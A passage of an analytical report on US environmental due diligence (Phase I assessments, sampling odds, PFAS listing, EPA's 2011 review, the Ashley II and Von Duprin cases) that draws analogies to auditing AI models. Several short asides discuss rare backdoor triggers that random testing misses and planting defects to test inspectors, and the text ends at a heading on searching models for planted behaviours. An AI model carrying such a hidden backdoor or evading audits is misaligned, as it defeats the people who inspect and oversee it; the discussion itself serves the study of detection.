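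Suppose the inspector interviews the owner on February 3, searches the databases and lien records on March 1, visits on March 10 and signs the report on March 20. The sale closes on August 15. The report is then 148 days old and seems current, but the interview is 193 days old and has expired, so the buyer has to have the interview repeated.

According to Banks, buyers using the 2013 edition could avoid updating the report by waiting until shortly before the purchase to finalise it. The 2021 edition requires the report to give the date of each key component. A buyer who overlooks this could pay for an inspection and then lose the defence because one interview was too old.

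A buyer may also reuse a report that someone else commissioned, if it meets the rule's objectives. They have to review it, update the expired parts and add their own inquiries about price, specialised knowledge and local information.

### Deciding where to sample

The Phase I report should include the inspector's opinion on what further investigation, if any, would be appropriate. For the shops, that would be sampling. The federal rule allows sampling to fill data gaps but does not require it, so a buyer can complete the inquiry strongly suspecting solvent without taking a sample to confirm it.

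If the buyer does order a Phase II assessment, each suspicion suggests a place to sample and a chemical to look for.

| Finding from Phase I | Where the crew samples | What the laboratory tests for |
|---|---|---|
| The machine stood at the rear wall | Soil and soil vapour under the floor there | PCE and the chemicals it breaks down into |
| Staff poured waste into a floor drain | Soil along the drainpipe, especially near the joints | The same |
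| Groundwater flows south | Wells near the southern boundary | The same |
| A filling station to the north had a leaking tank | A well near the northern boundary | Benzene and other petrol compounds |

The depth of a well also matters, because PCE is denser than water and can sink through the groundwater until it meets clay or rock. A shallow well might produce clean water while solvent lies 30 feet below it.

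The laboratory may then report a chemical as "not detected". This means that any amount in the sample was below the detection limit, the lowest concentration that the method can reliably distinguish from none. The buyer needs to know the detection limit to interpret the result. For example, the federal limit for PCE in drinking water is 5 micrograms per litre. If the detection limit is 1 microgram per litre, "not detected" means that the PCE in that sample was below the federal limit.

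The detection limit can be much higher, though. If a sample contains a lot of PCE, the laboratory may have to dilute it fiftyfold to measure the PCE, which raises the detection limits for the other chemicals in that test by the same factor. One of these is vinyl chloride, which forms as PCE breaks down and has a drinking-water limit of 2 micrograms per litre. If its detection limit is 50 micrograms per litre, the buyer cannot tell from a result of "not detected" whether the water exceeds the drinking-water limit.

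A clean result also applies only to the chemicals the laboratory tested for and the spot where the crew drilled. The limit on location is more serious because contamination can be patchy.

Suppose that contamination covers a share *p* of the lot, and that the crew takes *n* samples at random points. Each sample misses the contamination with probability 1 − *p*. If the points are independent, and a sample from a contaminated spot always gives a positive result, the chance that all of them miss is

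(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of a lot is contaminated and a Phase II crew takes ten samples at random spots, the chance that all ten come back clean is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Share of the area contaminated | All 10 samples miss | All 20 miss | All 60 miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 25% | 6% | 0.3% | almost never |

Evenly spaced points do slightly better than random ones. On a 20,000-square-foot lot, ten points on a square grid would miss a round patch of 1,000 square feet about half the time. Groundwater can also help, since it may carry the solvent into a plume much larger than the original spill. Even so, it is still hard to find a small patch with a few holes.

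Good records can make a bigger difference. Suppose the former employee's account and the patched concrete point to a strip of 4,000 square feet at the back of the lot. If the 1,000-square-foot contaminated patch is inside that strip, it covers 25% of the search area, and ten random samples there would all miss it only 6% of the time. Random sampling across the whole lot would need about 56 samples to get the same result.

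Of course, the former employee could have the wrong wall. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the patch is in the strip, and that otherwise it lies entirely outside, where the crew takes no samples. The chance of missing it is then

0.8 × 0.056 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 25%

That is still better than twenty random samples across the whole lot, which would miss it 36% of the time. A crew with ten samples does better by following the records than by sampling at random if the records point to the right strip more than about 43% of the time.

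Doubling the samples in the strip from ten to twenty lowers the chance of a miss only from 25% to 20%, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the records are wrong. The crew would do better to take some of the extra samples outside the strip, or the inspector could try to find a second former employee.

The records also affect how much a clean result should reassure the buyer. A buyer who thought before sampling that there was a 60% chance of a patch this size should lower that to about 27% after ten clean samples from the strip, but only to about 47% after ten from random points.

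The odds are worse for AI models. If one prompt in a million triggers a backdoor, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Model inspectors would therefore depend even more on clues about where to look, and a model may have no equivalent of a street directory.

### What the inspection leaves out

The Phase I standard does not cover asbestos, mould or wetlands, as Ward and Smith note. If the shops had asbestos in the ceiling, a compliant report would not have to mention it, even though removing it might cost the buyer more than a small solvent spill would.

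The federal rule and the ASTM standard also differ over petroleum. For an ordinary buyer, the rule covers only hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which generally exclude petroleum. It adds petroleum for people whose inquiry is funded by an EPA brownfields grant, which is federal money for assessing and cleaning up contaminated land. ASTM's definition of a recognized environmental condition includes petroleum products for everyone, so a buyer whose inspector uses the ASTM standard will hear about a filling station on the site even without a grant.

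The most important recent exclusion is PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a group of industrial chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and water-repellent clothing. A dry cleaner that waterproofed raincoats might have used both PFAS and PCE.

When ASTM published the 2021 edition of its standard, the Superfund law did not list any PFAS as hazardous substances. The edition calls them "emerging contaminants" and does not require inspectors to consider them, though a buyer or lender could pay to have them included. One commenter complained to EPA that even mentioning such chemicals might expose landowners to liability too early. EPA replied that an industry standard can include things the federal rule does not, and that nobody has to use the standard.

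EPA later added PFOA and PFOS, two of the most widely used PFAS, to the Superfund list. It proposed the designation in 2022 and announced the final decision in April 2024, and the designation took effect on July 8 of that year, according to EPA's *Designation of Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)*. The designation covers only those two chemicals, with their salts and structural isomers (variants with the same atoms in a different arrangement). A buyer who wants an assessment to cover other PFAS still has to ask for that.

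The closing date determined what a buyer's inquiry had to cover. Farella Braun + Martel's *“All Appropriate Inquiries” Will Need to Consider PFOA and PFOS*, a notice from a law firm, told buyers that the inquiry had to include the two chemicals for any purchase that closed on or after July 8. If the buyer of the shops had a report from May 2024 that did not mention PFAS, it would have been adequate for a closing on Friday, July 5, but not for one on Tuesday, July 9, although nothing on the lot had changed. The firm's *New PFAS Listing Under Superfund Will Lead to Major Expansion of Liability* warned that buyers with pending deals might have to extend inquiries they had already finished.

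The designation's effect on people who had already bought is less clear. As current owners, they could now face claims over PFOA in their soil, and it was too late to make a new inquiry before the purchase. A court would presumably judge their original inquiry by the list of hazardous substances on the day of the sale. But they would have to win that argument as defendants, and would probably have to take reasonable steps to deal with any PFOA found later.

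Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, challenged the designation in court. After the change of administration, EPA announced in September 2025 that it would keep the designation. It also planned a rule to govern future designations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported. On August 18, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenges in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS* (Leopold, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three judges agreed. The designation remains in force, and the challengers' only remaining options in court are a rehearing or Supreme Court review.

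Adding a chemical to the list does not guarantee that inspectors can say anything useful about it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *PFAS Polluters Soon To Be Held Accountable Under CERCLA* (2024) predicted that virtually every Phase I would warn of PFAS, because the chemicals are widespread and have many possible sources. A warning that appears in nearly every report does little to help a buyer choose between two properties. The firm suggested that buyers might need to test for PFAS instead.

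Inspectors can be more selective than that by concentrating on particular past uses. Thompson Hine's *EPA PFAS Brownfields FAQ*, a law firm's guide to the new requirements, lists firefighting foam, metal plating, textiles, paper and the processing of fluoropolymers (plastics that contain fluorine). It also mentions sewage sludge spread on land and liquid from landfills. An inspector could reasonably examine an old plating works more closely than an accountant's office. The dry cleaner is a harder case because it isn't on the list but may have handled water-repellent clothing, so the inspector would want to ask the former employee about that.

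Even after a positive test, the buyer may not know how much cleanup will cost. Brownfield sites have no single federal cleanup level for the two chemicals. EPA's *FAQs*, last updated in December 2025, leave both the screening and the cleanup levels to states and tribes. The same amount of PFOA could therefore cost more to clean up in one state than in another.

A Phase I only partly covers vapour from contaminated ground. PCE evaporates easily, and the vapour can rise through the soil and enter a building through cracks in its floor, a process called vapour intrusion. ASTM's 2013 edition added the identification of risks to indoor air, and vapour that moves through the soil from a neighbouring property can count as a recognized environmental condition. At the shops, the inspector should therefore consider whether PCE vapour could be entering the phone repairer's back room, but measuring the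 air there takes a Phase II. Vapour levels vary with the weather and the heating, so a clean sample from one mild day may not rule the problem out.

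## The 2011 review in which none of 35 reports was complete

The inspector who signs a Phase I report declares that the inquiry followed the federal rule. In 2010 a team from EPA's Office of Inspector General checked whether this was true of reports that EPA had paid for. The office is part of EPA, but Congress funds it separately to keep it independent. The team's review, *EPA Must Implement Controls to Ensure Proper Investigations Are Conducted at Brownfields* (February 14, 2011), found that none of the 35 reports the team read contained everything it should have.

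The reports came from EPA's assessment grants, which pay public bodies and non-profit groups to investigate land that may be contaminated. Recipients must follow the rule on all appropriate inquiries even if they never buy the land. EPA awarded 1,354 of these grants between 2002 and 2009, worth $306.8 million. The reviewers looked at eight, worth $2.14 million. They drew seven at random from New England and the Great Lakes states, two of EPA's ten regions, chosen because they received a lot of grant money and each official there oversaw many grants. The reviewers deliberately chose the eighth from the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific, because they thought EPA's supervision might be weaker there. They also wanted to include Puerto Rico, but grant recipients there had not yet finished any reports.

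The eight grants had produced 16 reports in New England, 10 in the Great Lakes states and 9 in the islands. The reviewers chose places where they expected weak supervision, so their results are not a national failure rate. The reports may also not be independent. All nine island reports came from one grant, and a town with several sites may hire the same firm for all of them, so one consultant's faulty template could explain several failures.

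### What was missing

All 35 reports stated that the inspector had followed the 2005 edition of ASTM's standard. The reviewers looked for four items in each.

| Item | Source of the requirement | Reports that fell short | Nature of the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the inspector's qualifications | Federal rule | 35 | 16 omitted, shortened or altered it; 19 generally had all three sentences but with inconsistent wording |
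| Inspector's signature | Federal rule | 9 | No signature from the responsible inspector |
| Statement on data gaps | Federal rule | 7 | No statement |
| Opinion in ASTM's set wording | ASTM standard | 35 | 33 omitted, shortened or changed parts of it; 2 had only minor changes |

Many of these faults were small. Some inspectors wrote "we" in the qualifications statement when only one person had signed, and some put their firm's name where the standard has a pronoun. Neither mistake makes it more likely that the inspector missed a buried tank.

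Other defects matter more. Some inspectors claimed only "general" conformance with the standard, so the reader can't tell which parts they skipped. An unsigned report leaves it unclear whether a qualified person supervised the work.

### Why nobody had noticed

EPA's staff were not checking the reports, even for something as easy to spot as a missing signature. A manager in the brownfields office told the reviewers that "as a general rule, nobody" read the reports through, and that supervising them was not the office's job. The regional officials who managed the grants thought that was up to the states or the inspectors. Neither the federal rule nor the office's manual had an instruction for them to check the reports.

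EPA relied instead on the inspector's signed declaration, which the reviewers called self-certification. The agency's lawyers objected to the term because "certify" can have a specific legal meaning for licensed engineers and an inspector who signs the declaration is not vouching for the condition of the land. The Inspector General accepted that "declaration" was the better legal term but still thought EPA should check the reports.

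A declaration like this can discourage careless work if someone compares it with the report and a false declaration has consequences. In this programme, nobody compared the declarations with the reports.

### EPA's reply

The EPA accepted some of the criticism and disputed the rest. Stanislaus (2011), the official responsible for the programme, replied in *OSWER Revised Response to EPA Office of Inspector General (OIG) Evaluation Report* and attached an opinion from the agency's lawyers.

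The lawyers pointed out that all 35 reports did contain an opinion on the condition of the site. The inspectors hadn't used ASTM's exact words, but the federal rule doesn't prescribe any wording. The lawyers argued that compliance depends on the rule even when an inspector uses the ASTM standard, so a report can depart from ASTM's wording and still comply. The Inspector General answered that an inspector who chooses the ASTM standard should follow all of it, and that EPA should use its grant agreements to settle any conflict between the standard and the rule.

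The seven reports without a statement on data gaps might also have been compliant. The rule requires an inspector to report only gaps that affect the ability to identify a release, and does not require a statement that there were none. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Close-out of OIG Report No. 11-P-0107* (2011) concedes this point but blames the confusion on EPA's training materials, which had listed "no discussion of data gaps" as a common problem.

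The lawyers seem to be right about the rule, but if the report on the three shops did not mention data gaps, the buyer could not tell whether the inspector had found every street directory or had not looked for any. The inspector could make this clear in one extra sentence.

Even if we accept all of the agency's objections and ignore the 19 qualifications statements with inconsistent wording, 16 reports had a missing, shortened or altered qualifications statement, and nine had no signature. The reviewers did not report how many had both faults, so between 16 and 25 of the 35 reports (46-71%) fell short of the federal rule. A few of the altered statements may also have been harmless. Stanislaus agreed that every report should include the signature and the required statements.

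The Inspector General also questioned the value of the reports and noted that EPA could reclaim grants if conditions justified it. The lawyers replied that EPA could do so only if a recipient "materially fails to comply", and that writing "we" instead of "I" would not count. EPA agreed to draft criteria for what counts as a material failure.

### What EPA changed afterwards

EPA promised training and a checklist for grant recipients. It also promised that regional officials would check a random 10% of the relevant grants each year and audit at least one report from each region's sample.

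EPA published the checklist in 2011 as *All Appropriate Inquiries Rule*. The recipient uses the current version (EPA 2025, revised April 2023) to confirm that the report contains the required opinions, comments on data gaps and signed declarations. The checklist includes the full text of the declarations and an instruction for inspectors to "use either 'I' or 'We'". The recipient's programme manager signs the checklist and sends it to EPA with the report.

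This should reduce the number of unsigned reports, because someone other than the inspector now has to check for the signature. But the programme manager works for the organisation that hired the inspector, so EPA is receiving a second declaration. The random checks would add an outside reader, though they would check only that the required items are present. Stanislaus stressed that EPA employees do not review the analysis or conclusions in the reports.

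It is unclear how consistently EPA has carried out the random checks. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Brownfields Program Management and Funding Allocations* (July 2025) does not answer the question. Congress had asked for a description of how EPA ran the brownfields programme and divided the money, so the auditors did not test Phase I reports and made no recommendations. They summarised four earlier reports on the programme but not the 2011 review. One of the four, from 2022, found that EPA had not finished all the corrections it promised after a 2017 audit of its brownfields loans, so its 2011 promise does not prove that it carried out the checks.

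The 2025 audit does give a reason to expect less scrutiny of the reports. EPA managed about 1,000 brownfields grants a year before Congress gave the programme an extra $1.5 billion in 2021, and it expects a peak of about 1,500 around fiscal 2027. The extra money also raised the number of regional staff positions from 108.5 to 156, but the number will fall back after fiscal 2026 unless funds are left over. Each regional position covered about nine grants before the increase and could cover about 14 at the peak. Officials who each handle about 50% more grants are unlikely to spend more time reading site assessments.

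In May 2025 the EPA Office of Inspector General also announced its *Audit of the EPA's Fiscal Year 2022 Brownfields Assessment Grants* (2025). The audit concerns the same type of grant as the 2011 review, so it could cover the reports themselves, but the announcement does not define its scope.

### Private buyers and cheap reports

The 2011 review covered only publicly funded reports. EPA's lawyers argued that private buyers have "an adequate incentive" to make sure the inquiry is done properly, because they may have to pay for the cleanup. This argument has some merit, since a private buyer might lose a legal defence if the report is unsigned, while a town that assesses a lot it will never own would not.

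But this is mainly an incentive to get the paperwork right, because a compliant report can support the defence even if the inspector missed something.

Practitioners had also been complaining about private reports. The day after the review came out, the New York environmental lawyer Schnapf (2011) attacked the "commodity shops" that produce cheap assessments in bulk. He was writing in *EPA's Inspector General reviews All Appropriate Inquiries reports*, an email discussion among people who work on contaminated land. He wrote that these shops typically miss earlier uses of a site, old tanks, vapour intrusion and contaminated groundwater nearby. He blamed EPA for setting inspectors' qualifications too low and wanted states to license inspectors, so that bad ones could lose their licences.

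Consultants in the same discussion blamed low fees for the poor reports. Jerry Kubal, a geologist in Florida, wrote that expenses take up more than half of the fee, and the rest covers only junior staff to interpret the findings and 15 minutes for a licensed geologist to review and sign the report. He blamed banks for choosing the lowest bidder and then demanding a lot of insurance because they know some of the reports will be bad. Ben Neal thought that a client paying $3,000 or $5,000 had a high chance of getting a very poor report. SCS Engineers' recent price range starts at $1,400, so some buyers now pay less than half of what Neal considered too little in 2011, even before adjusting for inflation.

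Strauss (2011), who had assessed sites for insurers in the early 1980s, thought the real problem was the users of the reports. He thought they wanted to "jump through a hoop" and did not much care about the condition of the site. He suggested that the government review the reports and withdraw the legal benefits from buyers who had not followed the procedure. Neal opposed routinely sending reports to regulators because clients order many of them while only considering a purchase.

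Kubal also described how a firm that loses money on a Phase I may be tempted to recover some of it by finding a reason to recommend a Phase II. Low prices could therefore lead firms to raise unnecessary suspicions of contamination as well as to miss signs of it.

These are the opinions of people with services to sell, and nobody in the discussion compared cheap reports with expensive ones. The 2011 review did not record what each report cost, either. Dividing $2.14 million by 35 gives about $61,000 per report, but assessment grants can also pay for things like inventories and planning. The complaint is old, though. *Standardizing Environmental Assessments*, written when the standard was still new, warned that some poorly trained assessors were using it as a formula for sites that needed different approaches.

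### How often a Phase I misses contamination

The reviewers in 2011 did not visit any of the 35 sites. An inspector might have found every old tank but written "we" instead of "I", or missed a dry cleaner despite using the perfect wording. To find out how often inspectors miss contamination, someone would have to re-inspect sites that inspectors had passed.

The largest body of data concerns sites that inspectors had not passed. Peacock, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Contamination Discovery Rates*, collected the results of Phase II assessments at 1,755 properties from 15 firms belonging to a bankers' environmental association. Crews detected some contamination at 80% of the sites and found it above a regulatory level at 54%. Inspectors' suspicions are right fairly often. But buyers rarely sample a site that nobody suspects, so the figures don't show how many contaminated sites the inspectors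 missed.

Suppose inspectors assess 1,000 sites and find reason to sample 200 of them. If 54% of the sampled sites exceed a regulatory level, inspectors have found 108 contaminated sites. If 2% of the other 800 are also contaminated, inspectors have missed 16 and found 87% of the total. If 10% are, they have missed 80 and found only 57%. The Phase II results would be the same in both cases.

*Tiered Due Diligence* (Peacock, 2020) came closer to measuring misses, but for a cheaper product called a transaction screen, which may use only one historical source. Peacock examined 138 apartment properties where a full Phase I had found a recognized environmental condition, to see whether a screen would have found it too. The screen would have missed the problem completely at 14 of them (10%), nearly always because it left out historical sources that the Phase I had used. At one property, only the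 street directories revealed a dry-cleaning plant that had operated until 1975. A screen there would have saved $1,000 to $1,500 compared with the full Phase I. The cleanup took three years and cost more than $850,000.

Peacock's firm sells full assessments, and her slides go too far in suggesting that 10% of all screens may miss a costly problem. Every property in her sample had a known problem, so the rate among ordinary apartment buildings should be much lower. She also counted the full Phase I as correct, so her method cannot detect any problem that the Phase I missed.

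Full assessments have missed contamination in individual cases. SCS Engineers' *Phase I Environmental Site Assessments Gone Wrong* (2024) describes a company, TC Rich, that commissioned a Phase I and some soil sampling before it bought a property in 2005. The soil seemed clean. TC Rich discovered contamination only because it needed another Phase I for a loan in 2015. This time the inspector flagged a chemical company that had once operated there, and sampling found PCE in the soil, groundwater and indoor air.

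Claims against consultants provide more examples of poor assessments but don't show how common they are. RT Specialty's *Allegations of Negligent Phase II Site Assessment* describes a case in which the insurer's own expert concluded that the consultant's Phase I and Phase II work fell below the profession's standard, and the insurer settled early. Other buyers may be unable to sue. SCS Engineers describes a site where an incomplete historical search missed radioactive contamination that could cost $4 million to $30 million to clean up, but the owner had no claim against the consultant because the report did not name the owner as a user.

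An inspector who misses contamination is not always at fault. Great American Environmental Division's *Phase 1 Missed the Mark* (2013) describes a company that found an unknown heating-oil tank when it began building on land where a Phase I had noted no contamination. If there was no record of the tank and no sign of it on the surface, even a careful inspector could have missed it.

The direct test would be to drill at a random selection of sites that had passed a Phase I. If crews sampled 200 and found nothing, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such sites had contamination that a Phase II would detect. At $12,785 each, the average in the bankers' study, this would cost about $2.6 million. The owners would have little reason to agree, because finding contamination could give them new duties and lower the property's value. This kind of test is easier to run on AI models,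 because researchers can plant a defect and see whether inspectors find it.

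## Ashley II: a buyer who inspected and still had to pay

A buyer can lose the defence even if its inspector finds the contamination. This happened to Ashley II of Charleston, a developer that bought most of a former fertilizer site in South Carolina. It lost the defence because of structures its inspector had flagged.

From 1906 to 1966, a company called Planters made phosphate fertilizer on the site, about 43 acres beside the Ashley River. Most of the arsenic and lead there came from slag that Planters spread to firm up its roads, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston* (4th Cir. 2013). Columbia Nitrogen bought the plant in 1966, stopped production in 1972 and later demolished it. In 1985 it sold the land to James Holcombe and Henry Fair, who did not learn of the contamination until 1990.

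Ashley bought 27.62 acres from them in November 2003 for $2.7 million. It knew about the contamination and planned to clean up the land and build on it. Ashley was unusually well prepared. One of its principals, Cherokee Investment Partners, had set aside a billion-dollar fund for buying brownfields. Ashley also hired an engineer who had worked on more than thirty Superfund sites and made him responsible for meeting every condition of the prospective-purchaser defence.

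### What the inspector flagged and what Ashley did about it

In *Ashley II of Charleston LLC v. PCS Nitrogen Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2011), the trial judge's findings describe a thorough investigation. The consulting firm GEL completed a Phase I in September 2003 and took 452 soil samples from 159 borings the next year.

GEL inspected again in 2007, when Ashley agreed to buy three more acres from Allwaste, a company that cleaned shipping containers. Allwaste's wash water drained into sumps, pits that hold waste water until a pump removes it. GEL found cracked and stained concrete and a sump clogged with silt and container residue. It listed the sumps and the concrete pads as recognized environmental conditions. GEL found no change when it updated the report in February 2008, and Ashley completed the purchase that May.

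In June 2008 Ashley had the buildings demolished but left the pads and sumps in place. With the roofs and pumps gone, rainwater filled the sumps and sometimes overflowed. Ashley had a protocol for breaking up concrete slabs and checking the ground beneath them, but did not follow it here. The engineer walked across the parcel, saw cracks in the pads and what looked like dirt in the trenches, and left. Ashley did not have the sumps cleaned and filled with concrete until September 2009, the month before the trial on costs began.

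By then PCS Nitrogen's consultants had sampled the sumps and found metals and solvents. Ashley had sued PCS in 2005 to recover $194,233 it had spent on the site, and PCS had replied that Ashley should pay part of the cost. EPA's staff had little reason to read brownfields reports closely, but PCS had a strong one because it faced a bill for land it didn't own.

### Three conditions that Ashley could not prove

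The trial court went through all eight conditions of the defence.

| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| All disposal happened before the purchase | Not proved; the sumps had probably leaked or overflowed |
| All appropriate inquiries | Met |
| Legally required notices | Met |
| Appropriate care | Not met; Ashley neglected the sumps, a trash pile and a worn limestone cover |
| Cooperation and access | Met |
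| Land-use restrictions | Met |
| Information requests and subpoenas | Met |
| No affiliation with a liable party | Not met; Ashley had released the sellers from liability |

The judge accepted the inquiry itself fairly easily. PCS pointed to inconsistencies between GEL's reports and ASTM's standard, but the judge thought they were not significant because Ashley had reasonably hired an expert and relied on its work.

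Ashley did worse when it had to prove that the sumps had not leaked. GEL had watched the water in the sumps for eight hours and concluded that all the loss was evaporation. But it measured only some of the sumps, and it disregarded its readings from one where the water had risen. Ashley had never tested the soil underneath. The judge struck its expert's opinion that nothing had leaked because Ashley had not disclosed it before trial. PCS did not have to prove a leak. Oddly, the same uncertainty helped Ashley on another condition, where the judge found that it had given all required notices because the record did not establish any release.

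The finding on affiliation is more debatable. The law exempts relationships created by the documents that transfer title, and Ashley had released the sellers as part of buying their land. But Ashley had also urged EPA not to pursue Holcombe and Fair for costs, and the judge thought Congress had meant to discourage that.

The appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, did not settle either question. In April 2013 it upheld the decision solely because the buyer had not proved that it took appropriate care. That was enough, since a buyer has to prove all eight conditions. The Fourth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on the limits of the defence, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher.

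The judges compared Ashley with an innocent landowner, who must take "due care" despite not having known about the contamination. They thought it logical to expect more from a buyer who did know, but decided only that such a buyer must take at least as much care. Their test was whether Ashley had taken every precaution that a reasonable and prudent person would have taken in its position. Ashley's own expert said the company should have filled the sumps a year earlier.

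Ashley argued that developers would avoid contaminated land if a minor mistake could make them liable for the cleanup. The court said this went too far, but Ashley had a point. The arsenic and lead came from the fertilizer business, and the trial judge found that any leaks from Allwaste's operations had added little to the need for cleanup. Ashley lost its protection for the whole site because of sumps on three acres it bought after filing the lawsuit.

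The duties Ashley neglected are what lawyers call continuing obligations. EPA's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchasers* describes a status that a buyer must "achieve and maintain". Ordinary building work can put that status at risk, because moving contaminated soil can count as a new disposal. Holcombe and Fair brought no hazardous substances to the site, but their grading and construction affected at least 27.9% of it. The Fourth Circuit held them liable for spreading the contamination, even without direct evidence that they had moved contaminated soil.

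### Why a 5% share became 24%

The trial court made Ashley liable for only 5% of the cleanup costs. It counted in Ashley's favour that the company had done no manufacturing on the site, had tested the land extensively and had cooperated with EPA. The court assigned 45% to Planters' successor, Ross, 30% to PCS, 16% to Holcombe and Fair, 3% to Allwaste and 1% to a container company.

But Ashley had agreed in its purchase contracts to cover the liabilities of Holcombe, Fair and Allwaste, so it also had to pay their 19%. In its final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina therefore ordered PCS to reimburse $147,617 of the $194,233 and to pay 76% of future costs, leaving Ashley with 24%.

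In December 2013 EPA ordered Ashley and seven others to clean up the site, at an estimated cost of $9 million, according to EPA's *Case Summary*. On that estimate, the failed defence cost Ashley $450,000 for its own 5% share, and its promises to the sellers cost it $1.71 million for their 19%. Ashley would probably have owed the larger sum even if its defence had succeeded.

Ashley's bill could also grow, because Ross had dissolved. The trial judge said that if Ross could not pay, the other liable parties would cover its share in proportion to their own. Ashley's share would then rise from 24% to 24/55, or about 44%, which is $3.9 million of a $9 million cleanup. The litigation continued, and Ashley was again among the defendants in *PCS Nitrogen, Inc. v. Ross Development Corp* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina.

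PCS had never owned any of the land, so its 30% share also came from a contract. In 1986 its predecessor bought most of Columbia Nitrogen's business, a year after Columbia Nitrogen sold the Charleston site. The predecessor received a $5 million discount for taking the business "as is". The contract's wording was ambiguous, but the courts concluded that the buyer had accepted the old company's unknown environmental liabilities. A buyer of an AI developer's assets could make a similar mistake by inspecting the current model and overlooking a clause about earlier ones.

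### When the defence succeeded

A manufacturer called Major did better in Indianapolis, though only on some of its land. It had acquired several neighbouring industrial properties where earlier owners had dumped solvents. The solvents merged into a groundwater plume about three-quarters of a mile long, and vapour entered about 40 homes. Von Duprin, whose predecessor had owned a factory nearby, spent money on the cleanup and sued the other owners.

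Nobody alleged that Major had released anything, so its defence depended mainly on its inquiries before each purchase. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Von Duprin LLC v. Moran Electric Service, Inc* (2019) ruled that Major was not liable for contamination from either the Moran property or a packaging plant. The Seventh Circuit's *Von Duprin LLC v. Moran Electric Service, Inc* (2021) upheld the defence for the Moran property, where Major had completed the inquiry in full and on time. The defence also held for the packaging plant.

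It failed for a paper plant because the Phase I report lacked the required statements about the inspector's qualifications. It also failed for the fourth property, where Major took a 99-year lease in November 2007, relying on an assessment from September 2006, and made a full inquiry only when it bought the land in 2013. The court held that Major became an operator when the lease began, so the 2006 assessment was too old and the 2013 inquiry came too late. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advises tenants who may buy later to have the Phase I done before they sign the lease.

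Ashley inspected adequately but neglected what it found. Major had not caused a release, and its legal results varied between properties because its paperwork did. The South Carolina judge excused departures from ASTM's standard, but the Seventh Circuit did not excuse missing statements that the federal rule itself requires. According to Taft's *Seventh Circuit Confirms That Strict Compliance is Necessary*, a law firm's commentary, the decision means that only full compliance is enough. On that reading, a private buyer could have lost the defence because of some of the 16 reports in EPA's 2011 review with missing, shortened or altered qualifications statements.

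In *Von Duprin*, the Seventh Circuit therefore made the inquiry requirement stricter in practice but left the Fourth Circuit's standard of care alone. It also threw out the trial court's division of costs, which had charged Major $510,000, and sent that question back for a new decision.

A buyer without a defence can also have to pay a much larger share of the cleanup costs than Ashley's 5%. In 2019 the Seventh Circuit upheld a 25% share for a buyer that had not contributed to the contamination but had known about the risks, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Seventh Circuit Affirms 25% Allocation to No-Fault Purchaser in Superfund Litigation*.

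### Suing the inspector

Ashley could hardly blame GEL for the sumps, because GEL had reported them. A buyer whose inspector negligently misses a problem may have a claim under state law, usually for breach of contract or professional negligence. The buyer has to show that a competent inspector would have found the problem and that missing it caused the loss.

The client who ordered the report has the best claim. Lenders, later buyers and even the client's sister companies may have no claim unless the report names them as users or the inspector has given them a reliance letter, which permits them to rely on it. The letter can also matter for the Superfund defence. Pillsbury warns that without such permission, courts are unlikely to accept a report prepared for an affiliated company. This is a particular danger in property deals because the investor who orders the report often sets up a separate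 company to take title.

Contracts also commonly cap the inspector's liability. Suppose a consultant charges $4,000 for a Phase I under a contract that caps damages at $50,000, then negligently misses contamination that costs $1.5 million to clean up. The buyer can recover only about 3% of the loss from the consultant. State law determines whether a cap is enforceable, and courts are generally less willing to enforce one after gross negligence. A higher cap would give the inspector more reason to be careful, but would probably raise the fee.

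### Whether buyers gain by not looking

Ashley's experience might suggest that buyers should learn as little as possible. The trial judge quoted EPA guidance that gives this worry some support, under which knowing about contamination before the purchase "could result in greater reasonable steps obligations". If GEL had never mentioned the sumps, PCS would have found it harder to prove that Ashley should have filled them sooner.

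A buyer who skips the inspection forfeits the defence, so the temptation is to order a Phase I that meets the rule and then avoid optional sampling. Suppose a buyer has a valid Phase I and is considering a Phase II at $12,785, the average price in the bankers' study. There is a 20% chance that it would reveal a leak that costs $30,000 to fix. If the leak continues and a court later blames the buyer, the buyer loses the defence and pays $450,000, the same as Ashley's share. The 20% and the $30,000 are invented.

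| What the buyer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Samples and fixes any leak | $18,785 |
| Does not sample; a court would blame the buyer for 10% of leaks | $9,000 |
| Does not sample; a court would blame the buyer for 50% of leaks | $45,000 |
| Samples and ignores any leak; a court would always blame the buyer | $102,785 |

Finding the leak and ignoring it is the worst choice. Not looking is cheapest if the buyer thinks a court is more than about 79% likely to excuse ignorance of the leak, so the objection holds for some buyers.

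Ignorance is less attractive than the table suggests. Sampling before the purchase can help the buyer negotiate a lower price, and the trial judge counted Ashley's extensive testing in its favour when dividing the costs. Other liable companies may also do the sampling themselves, as PCS did. In the 2014 article *Tomorrow's News Today*, Thomas, a Superfund litigator, predicted more claims that a current owner's negligence had voided the defence. Such claims give opponents a reason to look for whatever the buyer overlooked.

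The temptation could be stronger with AI models, because the records alone are less likely to expose a defect. If a rule for model buyers also left testing optional, a buyer could read the developer's documents, decline to test for dangerous capabilities and still claim the defence. The rule would prevent this if it made certain tests a condition of the defence and required the buyer to act on the results.

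## AuditBench: searching 56 models for planted behaviours

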